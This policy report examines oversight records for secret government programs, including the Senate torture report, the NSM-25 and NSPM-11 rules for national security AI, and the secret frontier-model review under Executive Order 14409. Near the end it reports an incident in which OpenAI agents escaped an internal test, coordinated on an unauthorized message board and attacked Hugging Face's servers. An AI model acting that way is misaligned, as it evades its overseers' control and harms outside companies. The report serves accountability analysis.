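Richard Burr, who had signed the minority views, succeeded Feinstein as committee chairman. In a letter of January 14, 2015, Burr (2015) asked Obama to return every copy of the report at once and to keep it out of the executive branch's filing systems. Agencies that wanted to read it could apply to the committee. Two days later Feinstein (2015) urged Obama to do the opposite, because future officials would need the full history to avoid repeating it. Obama was still president and Brennan still ran the CIA. A congressional election alone had led to the committee's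 chairman trying to recall a report that the committee had sent out five weeks earlier.

Obama did not return the copies, but his officials barely used them. Human Rights First's *Obama Administration Has the Full Torture Report* (2015) quotes a letter in which several rights groups complained that four agencies had locked their copies away almost unread. Part of the reason was a lawsuit in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sought the report under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers agency records but not congressional ones. If an agency had filed the report and relied on it, that might have strengthened the argument that the report had become an agency record.

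In May 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the ACLU, holding that Feinstein and Bond's letter of June 2009 had kept the report under the committee's control even after copies went to agencies (Edwards, 2016, *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*). The letter had been meant as protection against the CIA, but seven years later it kept the report from the public and supported the claim of a chairman who wanted the copies back. The same rule would apply to a committee's secret study of an AI program if its leaders wrote a similar letter, and the committee's next chair could then decide who read the study.

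Another attempt to protect the report failed in 2016, when the Archivist of the United States, David Ferriero, refused a request from the National Security Archive and other groups to declare it a federal record. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reported that the CIA's inspector general had destroyed his office's copy by mistake. Feinstein asked the White House how it was protecting the remaining copies.

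Obama's lawyer answered her on December 9, 2016, six weeks before Donald Trump took office. In his letter, Eggleston (2016) wrote that Obama would preserve the report under the Presidential Records Act and restrict access to classified material for the full twelve years. That period runs until January 2029, and the report could stay classified after that. Eggleston added that the decision did not affect the copies held by agencies. Just Security's *At Least One Copy of the Senate Torture Report Will Be Preserved* argued that those copies mattered more, because Trump had openly advocated torture and any officials he asked to revive the program would need to read what had gone wrong.

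Judges protected some copies of the Senate report at the request of prisoners' lawyers. In December 2016, federal judge Royce Lamberth ordered the Justice Department to deposit a copy with his court for a case that al-Nashiri had brought. In January 2017, another federal judge ordered the same in Abu Zubaydah's case, and a military judge at Guantánamo Bay told the Pentagon to preserve its copy.

In the spring of 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear the ACLU's appeal, and Burr again asked for the copies. Under Trump, some agencies complied. The table shows the status of each of the eight copies in June 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017) and the paper's earlier report.

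| Who received the report in 2014 | What had happened to the copy by June 2017 |
|---|---|
| President Obama | The National Archives held it with his presidential papers |
| CIA director | The CIA had returned it to the committee |
| Director of national intelligence | The director's office had returned it to the committee |
| CIA inspector general | The inspector general's office had destroyed it by mistake |
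| Attorney general | The Justice Department was keeping it under a court order |
| Secretary of defense | The Pentagon was keeping it under a court order |
| Secretary of state | The State Department had it locked away |
| FBI director | The FBI had it locked away |

Burr said he was protecting the intelligence sources and methods described in the report. Feinstein accused him of trying to "erase history". The committee still had the report, but CIA officers who wanted to consult it now needed the chairman's permission. The agency kept its own 2013 response, which it released again, largely unchanged, more than a decade after writing it.

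## The rules for national security AI, from NSM-25 in 2024 to NSPM-11 in 2026

On October 24, 2024, twelve days before the election that returned Donald Trump to office, President Biden issued NSM-25, a memorandum setting the main rules for how the military and the intelligence agencies use AI. President Trump cancelled those rules in June 2026 and replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11. Senator Feinstein had feared that a later president might cancel Obama's interrogation order just as easily.

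Both memorandums apply to national security systems, the computers and networks that agencies use for intelligence, military command and classified work. The main text of each is public, and each provides for a classified annex that only cleared officials may read.

### What Biden required of agencies

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed agencies to adopt AI faster while controlling its risks. It left most of the controls to a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which banned nine kinds of use, some with exceptions. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, or to remove a human from actions critical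 to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained staff overseeing the estimates. They could circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output only if the report carried a sufficient warning.

The framework allowed other risky uses, which it called "high-impact", with safeguards. These included identifying people by their faces or other physical traits in real time for military action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and designing or testing sensitive nuclear, chemical or biological materials. Before using AI in these ways, an agency had to write down the expected benefits and the risks and test the system in realistic conditions. Where practicable, people who had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it. The agency then had to monitor the system for as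 long as it was in use.

Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, who could waive a safeguard for a particular system for up to a year at a time. To grant a waiver, the officer had to find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, obstruct critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. Each agency also had to send the adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact uses, including those under waivers.

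A newly appointed official could have learned a lot from that inventory, but it covered uses of AI, not models. NSM-25 had called for an inventory of "high-impact AI use and AI systems", while the framework's instructions cover only use cases. An agency that had secretly trained a powerful model but not yet used it for anything high-impact would have had nothing to enter in the inventory.

Test results might have filled part of that gap. NSM-25 required any agency that ran or paid for AI safety tests to share the results within 30 days with the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, as far as classification rules allowed. Someone outside the agency would then have held a second copy. NSM-25 also required the National Security Agency and the Energy Department to build the capacity to test models in secret for cyberattack and nuclear risks.

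Neither of Biden's documents required a new report to Congress. Seven departments and offices were to report to the president every year for at least five years, through the national security adviser, on how they had carried out the memorandum and its annex. Congress could still have learned about the waivers indirectly. Agencies' privacy and civil liberties officers had to describe every waiver and the reasons for it in the reports they already owed to several congressional committees under a 2007 law. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments also had to publish their number of waivers each year, so a committee could have asked about a sharp increase.

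### What survived January 2025

Biden left office 88 days after signing NSM-25. By then only the shortest deadlines had passed, such as the 60-day limit for appointing agency AI officers. The safeguards for high-impact uses took effect in April 2025, and the first yearly reports were due on July 21. Nearly all the work therefore fell to the appointees of Donald Trump, who disliked the policy.

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. On January 23, he signed another order that required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. This was milder than the instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models that Klare (2026) describes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. NSM-25 was not publicly repealed during the review, since Trump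 still had to rescind it in June 2026. On paper, agencies had to follow Biden's rules for more than sixteen months of Trump's term.

It is much less clear whether they did. The analysts and campaigners who compared the two memorandums in the summer of 2026 cited no inventory, waiver count or yearly report from those months. Agencies may have produced them, and the congressional committees may have received some of the waiver reports, but there is no good public evidence either way. This is hard to find out because, under Biden's arrangements, almost everything went to the national security adviser. From May 2025 that was Marco Rubio, who was also secretary of state, so the State Department's July report, if anyone wrote it, would have gone to the head of the department that produced it. Another report was due from the Agency for International Development, which the administration had dismantled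 by then.

Biden tried to make his reporting system outlast his term by ordering at least five years of reports. Only the first round came due before Trump rescinded the memorandum.

### What NSPM-11 changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", but does not list that guidance. It almost certainly includes the framework, because officials wrote the framework to carry out NSM-25. It may also include the rules that individual departments wrote under Biden's memorandum, although another clause has the departments update their policies instead of starting again.

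The old rules ended at once, but Trump gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to write new ones. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for national security systems, were to issue a policy on governing AI, including "implementation and reporting requirements". In the meantime there was no public, government-wide list of forbidden or high-impact uses. Ordinary law still applied, and so did the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump also wanted updated within 90 days. Congress had also adopted a statement of policy in December 2024, independent of both memorandums, that AI should not displace human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

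The classified annex was due on the same day as the policy. Biden's public text mentioned that his annex dealt with adversaries' use of AI, while Trump's describes the subject only as "sensitive national security issues". As of early December 2026, neither the new annex nor the governance policy appears to have been announced. Officials may still have met the deadline, because they can issue an annex secretly and circulate a policy only inside the agencies. It is also unknown who has read the annex. Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials, all in the executive branch, and the public text does not provide for showing the annex to a congressional committee.

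NSPM-11 also has waivers, but they apply to contracts with suppliers. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, for example to test a company's model or to keep a critical mission running. The agency head must personally report each exception in writing to the president's national security and science advisers within 30 days. Under Biden, agencies reported to the White House when they set aside a safety practice, whereas the public text of Trump's memorandum requires them to report when they keep a supplier they would otherwise have to drop.

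| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11's public text (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine listed uses | Censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Listed, with required safeguards | Not defined |
| Inventory | Yearly, to the national security adviser | None |
| Waivers | From safeguards, reported within three days | From ending suppliers' contracts, reported within 30 days |
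| Public figures | Yearly number of waivers | None |
| Progress reports | Yearly to the president, for at least five years | None, though the governance policy may add some |
| Congress | Waivers in civil liberties officers' reports | No report named |

The clause on suppliers' control over AI has attracted the most attention. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A later administration would therefore inherit tools that still worked. It would also inherit test results that still described the model in use, because the supplier could not secretly replace the model after the tests.

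But a supplier's staff may be the only people outside government who know what a classified model is for. Much of what the public knows about the Pentagon's plans for AI came out because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. A company that objects repeatedly now risks losing its contracts across the national security agencies, so companies will probably object less often and less publicly.

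Another clause bears directly on secret development because it lets agencies "develop AI technologies internally" where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The clause is not evidence that any agency has trained a frontier model, and the permission was not entirely new. Biden's framework also covered AI that agencies developed themselves, and NSM-25 encouraged them to pool research on general-purpose systems. But Biden published safeguards that such a system would have to meet before high-impact use, and Trump's public text has no equivalent. The clause does not require an agency to notify anyone before it starts. The reporting laws for special access and controlled access programs would still apply, but only if the agency used those controls.

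Agencies must share what they build "where possible", and they had 120 days to start exchanges for passing models and data to one another. With wider sharing, more people would know a model existed, so that knowledge would be less likely to leave with one administration. Inspectors would also have more copies to find if a later president ordered the model deleted.

NSPM-11 calls for a plan to build secure computing centers and a range for testing AI, "subject to the availability of appropriations". The appropriations committees would have to approve money for new buildings, so Congress might notice the computers before the models trained on them. An agency could request money for a data center without explaining which models it intends to train there.

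### The case for the change

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 says Biden's memorandum was outdated, slowed agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly while China tried to copy American models.

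The argument about speed has some merit. Biden's framework required a written assessment, realistic testing and continuing reviews for each high-impact use, which could take months at an agency with few AI specialists. An officer who feared that delay would lead to deaths might reasonably have preferred a faster rule. But the framework already let the chief AI officer waive a safeguard that seriously obstructed critical operations. The number of waivers would have shown how often agencies needed them, but the administration's fact sheet didn't include it.

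Dependence on one supplier was also a real danger, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, but NSM-25 is harder to blame for it. Biden's memorandum asked for purchasing rules that would give the government a wide range of AI systems and keep the market competitive. The Pentagon announced its agreements with eight suppliers while NSM-25 was still in force.

The administration's third argument is about the chain of command, which runs from voters through the president to commanders. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use, on the principle that elected leaders, not companies or regulators, should decide how the military fights. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging military technology, supports the principle. He and Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, assess the memorandum separately for the Council on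 Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" from Biden's policy, and Nguyen thinks the new memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, from an AI policy group, is similarly favorable.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, whereas Klare thinks the administration became more cautious. They disagree partly because Klare compares NSPM-11 with Trump's own 2025 policies, which had few restraints, while *Speed Over Caution* compares it with Biden's. Horowitz is right that the broad principles hardly changed, since both presidents wanted reliable AI under human responsibility. But the procedures for checking that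 those principles were followed did change, or at least disappeared from public view.

Nguyen also contrasts Biden's use of a civilian standards body to test frontier models with Trump's decision to bring testing inside the national security agencies. The contrast is weaker for AI that those agencies meant to use themselves, because NSM-25 already left its evaluation to the agency concerned. The agencies no longer have to send the results to the Commerce Department, however. A separate order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, deals with companies' models before their public release.

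### Objections from EPIC and Congress

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objected within days. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect civil liberties without explaining how, and that it drops a detailed list of banned and high-impact uses without a comparable replacement. EPIC also objects to a reference to laws on the privacy and civil liberties "of American citizens", because many constitutional rights also protect noncitizens in the United States.

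EPIC wrote on June 9, months before the new governance policy was due, and that policy could restore some of the safeguards. But if it did so in secret, people outside government could not compare it with Biden's list or tell whether agencies were breaking it. The wording about citizens may have less legal effect than EPIC fears. The same paragraph of NSPM-11 requires agencies to follow the Constitution, and a president cannot remove anyone's constitutional rights by leaving them out of a memorandum. An agency lawyer who wanted a narrow reading could still cite the wording about citizens.

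Members of Congress reacted more slowly, and their public questions were about the administration's AI policy more broadly. On August 3 five Senate Democrats asked officials to explain their "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). They included Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The letter was mainly about the administration's dealings with AI companies, but a public question from a member of the Gang of Eight is notable.

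Horowitz objects instead that responsibility within the chain of command protects people only if the officials who enforce it respect outside checks. He thinks trust between the White House and Congress on AI has broken down. In his view, the memorandum's language on accountability might have reassured legislators under another president, but it is harder to rely on under one who has resisted limits on executive power.

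### The House letter on chatbots and military operations

On October 28, 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking members of the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump to ask whether he had been taking advice from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) traces the question to an Oval Office meeting in December 2025, where Trump reportedly spent hours questioning Grok with Musk present. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. A few weeks later, Trump ordered the operation that captured Maduro. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that there is no evidence that Grok determined the decision.

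The letter published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) is openly partisan, but it cites two military cases that matter more for oversight. Earlier in 2026, according to CNN, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report alleged that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. The letter also quotes Bloomberg's finding that "overreliance" on AI contributed to a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed at least 123 children.

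Biden's framework had covered both kinds of error. It restricted the use of AI to judge whether civilians were near a target, as well as intelligence reports based solely on AI output, and it required agencies to guard against overreliance in high-impact uses. A committee investigating either case would want to know which rules applied at the time, whether anyone had assessed the system, and whether an officer had waived a safeguard. It would also want the prompts, because without them it may be impossible to tell whether the error came from the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer.

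Raskin and Garcia therefore concentrated on records. They argued that official prompts and the chatbots' answers belong to the United States under the Presidential Records Act, and the White House must keep them. They asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that they wanted to hear about retention policies, contracts with AI suppliers, access to the data and past incidents that had raised concerns.

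Biden's framework would not have covered Trump's conversations with AI, because NSM-25 exempted the Executive Office of the President. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives wants agency officials to keep AI exchanges they rely on to make decisions or conduct official business. But each agency judges when a chat is important enough to count as a record. For example, an analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship's cargo may not learn until much later that the answer nearly caused a confrontation.

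A White House official replied, in a statement to Politico, that the White House keeps every record the law requires, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. In that statement, the official did not say whether chatbot conversations are required records. The administration was disputing the Presidential Records Act in court at the time. At the end of April, Bruggeman and Charalambous (2026) reported in *Senate Democrats press White House over loosened record-keeping policy* that senators had warned a new White House policy could let officials "unlawfully destroy important records". The May court order enforcing the act also covers text messages about official work, including those on Signal, according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026).

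It is unclear whether the White House gave the briefing. By November 20 Raskin had widened his demands, asking agencies to preserve their records and investigate possible deletions before his party took control of Congress. News Made Clear's *Democrats ask Trump agencies to preserve records as White House disputes demands* (2026) reports that the White House again said it followed the rules and disputed his authority to make the requests. Raskin and Garcia are in line to chair their committees when the new Congress meets in January 2027. As chairs they could subpoena chatbot records, but a subpoena will be of little use if nobody kept them.

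### Rules that rest on a president's signature

A president can make rules for classified AI much faster than Congress can. Biden's framework applied to every national security agency at once, when Congress had passed nothing like it, and whoever takes office in January 2029 could restore it the same day. But if agencies stopped listing their high-impact uses in 2026, the new administration would have to reconstruct more than two years of decisions from contracts, computer logs and the memories of staff who had stayed. It would also inherit the models agencies had trained in the meantime and the contracts written to suit NSPM-11.

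Biden's memorandum may also have lost much of its effect long before Trump rescinded it. The officials who were supposed to receive the inventories worked for a president who considered the arrangement a burden, and they could ignore a missing inventory without outsiders noticing. Nobody could sue over it either, because the framework, like NSPM-11, creates no rights enforceable in court.

Once Congress had written Obama's limit on interrogation methods into law, Trump could not cancel it by signing an order. Nguyen wants Congress to protect rules for AI in the same way, by putting the main parts of NSPM-11 into defense and intelligence legislation, including its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and its accountability arrangements. Horowitz warns that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets. Even so, if a law had required agencies to send their AI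 inventories to Congress, a committee chair could have asked in 2025 why one had not arrived.

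## The unpublished federal review of frontier AI models in 2026

Three days before he signed NSPM-11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. Officials finished the rules for these reviews by August 1, 2026, and showed them to a few companies, but were still withholding the whole text from the public at the end of October. Because the companies own the models, a future administration that wanted to know what the reviews found would have to ask the companies as well as its own agencies.

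### What the order set up

The June 2 order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process". According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the benchmark measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, which would include finding and exploiting flaws in software. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold after consulting several officials, including the national cyber director, who coordinates computer security policy from a White House office.

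The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for the companies. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which it can help officials choose. Those partners use the model early to make critical infrastructure more secure, so the public may wait longer than 30 days for it.

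Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to give the Commerce Department's standards agency access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service also warned that the new reviews could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review period was too short.

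The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute. But the clause only limits how officials can interpret the order. It does not stop them from using other powers, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

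On June 12 the department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for records of the reviews. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model widely in July, after the administration agreed.

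The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticizes Trump, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its main point is still persuasive, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best products in an afternoon will find it hard to refuse a request from the same government.

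### From the August meeting to the October refusal

People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details of the framework before the White House presented it at a meeting on August 4. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. She describes the text as a draft and could not tell whether it was final. A White House official had already said it was finished on schedule, and the version the government later listed in court is dated July 31.

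According to Semafor, officials told the companies that the government would not publish the framework but would hold a public event about it later that month. The day before, a White House official had conceded that the text was unclassified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meeting, cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. The framework covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, fewer employees can use it, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single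 office in charge.

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 and sued them on September 1. By mid-September the White House science office had released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved.

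Twenty-eight organizations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to Trump on September 9 to ask him to publish the framework. The signatories accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but they wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure of the reviews (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

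The government gave its fullest answer on October 30, in a letter to Protect Democracy and an index of the records it had found. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes both documents. The government refused to release any part of the 30 records, totaling 60 pages. The table separates what the order itself made secret from what officials have chosen to withhold.

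| Information | Does the order classify it? | What the government has done |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Yes | Kept both secret |
| Text of the framework, seven pages | No | Withheld it, partly on national security grounds |
| Names of trusted partners, in 28 messages to AI companies | No | Withheld them on grounds of national security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, and commercial confidentiality |
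| Legal basis, in a draft of the order dated May 24 | No | Withheld it as internal or legal advice |

The national security claim over the framework is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the exemption the government cited covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the document after the meeting, or parts of it may describe the secret threshold. They could normally black out such parts and release the rest, but the government wrote in its letter that it could not reasonably separate any of the text for release. It also warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which is close to the test for Top Secret. If the text was already that sensitive on August 4, everyone from the companies who saw it needed a clearance.

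Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued in September that the order makes only the benchmarking method secret. The group said in its complaint that it was not asking for the classified benchmark or threshold. In the documents it reviewed in early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

### Who in Congress has read the rules

There is no public evidence that any member or committee of Congress has read the framework. The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration on August 3 were still asking what standards it used, which officials made the decisions and under what legal authority. They included Mark Warner, a member of the Gang of Eight, and Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the effort and sits on both the Intelligence and Armed Services committees (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press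 Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). If the administration had briefed any Democrats by then, Warner and Gillibrand would have been likely choices.

The senators wrote the day before the companies' meeting, so their letter doesn't show what they learned afterward. They asked for a reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On September 1, Protect Democracy alleged in its complaint that Congress had still not seen the rules, and a week later the 28 organizations wrote that legislators needed full access to them. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were pressing officials in early October about industry's influence on the framework. A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed who had access to the framework as unknown to outsiders.

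Officials could have briefed a few congressional leaders without announcing it, as they did with the NSA's surveillance program, but the order does not require them to tell anyone in Congress. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role.

The older reporting laws may not help much either. The NSA could avoid notifying the intelligence committees of the benchmark by classifying it without making it a controlled access program. That would leave only the agency's general duty to report intelligence activities, and its lawyers could argue that testing an American company's product is not an intelligence activity. Committee members could reply that the tests teach the agency how a model breaks into computers, which is useful for spying. *NSA wants access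 to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" models, without naming the companies taking part.

A congressional committee can ask for the seven-page framework without a reporting law. The Center for American Progress called for hearings and suggested that the next Congress hold them if this one would not. The House committees that change hands in January 2027 could demand the framework then. Members have also introduced bills to replace the voluntary reviews with rules set by law.

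### The case for secrecy, and the critics' answer

A public benchmark would help attackers. Hickok opposes the order's secrecy but acknowledges that classifying the tests keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Publication could also make the tests unreliable, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and one who knew the threshold could aim for a score just below it.

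There is a reasonable argument for protecting the trusted partners' names, too. A list of the companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool would show a foreign spy agency where to look for it. The government also says it drew the names from confidential customer lists that the AI companies submitted.

Neither argument explains why the procedures have to be secret. An attacker gains little from knowing which office makes a decision, how long it has, or how a company can challenge the result. In their August letter, the senators asked about these procedures, including how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards) from a capability too dangerous to release (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They had a practical reason to ask because, according to their letter, later accounts described the concern behind the June shutdown of Anthropic's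 models as a narrow jailbreak.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, told Semafor that the administration was devising something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had. Companies were more immediately concerned that those left out of the August meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, which would undermine the framework's purpose.

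The Center for American Progress worries most about favoritism, for example that the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and the order describes early access as a way to protect critical infrastructure. But outsiders cannot check who the partners are. A committee chair or GAO could inspect the list in confidence and confirm that it contained no improper partners, without helping foreign spies.

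### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, a week after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He wanted it to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton would lead the force, which would consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, would help run it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

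Clayton was new to intelligence oversight of AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee had held his confirmation hearing only in July. The June order does not name the director of national intelligence among the officials responsible for the reviews, so he may have had to learn about them from the NSA and the national cyber director's office.

A new president could dissolve the force or leave it without a leader. Both Clayton and the commission's chairman owe their positions to Trump, and their successors would need someone to explain what the force had decided. Its records might also be hard to follow, because they would be split between Clayton's office and the president's papers.

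### What the next officials would find

The NSA could probably explain the benchmark to a new administration in January 2029. Its analysts are career staff, and its director is usually a general or admiral who does not leave when the president does, although Trump dismissed one in April 2025. The agency's staff should know which models crossed the threshold, but they might not know why the government asked one company to delay a release but allowed another to proceed, since officials outside the NSA took part in the reviews.

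The national cyber director, a political appointee who would normally leave with the president, holds much of that knowledge. The office's files should stay, because Protect Democracy's complaint describes the office as an agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and such offices normally keep their records under the Federal Records Act even when they are part of the White House. The order also involves the president's chief of staff, whose records are presidential records and leave at the end of the term.

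The October index suggests what a successor would find. The 28 messages about trusted partners run from June 25 to September 17, so officials began approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. A new lawyer looking for the reviews' legal authority might find only the discussion in the May 24 draft order, because the government cited that record when Protect Democracy asked about legal authority. The government cited the same draft for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order created and the White House announced in July. The index contains no terms of participation for the clearinghouse, although companies were already sending it information.

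Informal requests from officials would be harder to trace. In August the senators asked how the administration records its requests, made "formally or informally", for a company to change a model, particularly when it hints that it may impose export controls if the company refuses. If an official made such a request by phone, the company's notes might be the only record.

The companies also hold most of the technical evidence. The order gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and does not provide for it to keep a copy. An official who doubted a test result from 2026 could repeat the test only if the company still had the same version of the model and agreed to share it. The government might have its own test logs, but it would not have the company's training records or internal test results. Axios reported that officials at the August meeting encouraged companies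 to submit models as close to release as possible, so what a company learned from earlier versions may also stay with it. Federal records laws generally do not require a company to preserve such material, though a contract or court order can.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigation depended on the cooperation of OpenAI, which invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and how about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their report came out in August, on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. A new administration could read both reports, but it would need the transcripts from OpenAI to check them against the evidence.

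## Bills of 2026 that would require reports on intelligence agencies' AI

Executive Order 14409 requires no reports to Congress, but in 2026 both intelligence committees wrote bills that would give them more information about the intelligence agencies' own AI. Each year the committees draft an intelligence authorization act. The act's public text changes the laws that govern the 18 agencies, and a secret schedule authorizes their budgets. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) has eleven sections on AI. The committee approved it 14 to 3 on May 20, sixteen days before Trump signed NSPM-11.

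### Reports on new uses of AI

Section 705 would require the director of national intelligence to send both intelligence committees a classified report on any "novel use" of AI that an intelligence agency was considering for the coming year. The first report would be due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, with another every 180 days after that. A use would count as novel if it involved a capability missing from the agency's inventory of AI uses, broke a restriction in that inventory, or met the executive branch's definition of high-impact.

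For each use, the committees would learn the purpose, the hardware and software, the risks and safeguards, and any expected rise in cost. The director would also have to describe the tests done so far and those still needed, and say whether the agencies could pay for them. The Pentagon's reports under section 119 need not mention tests.

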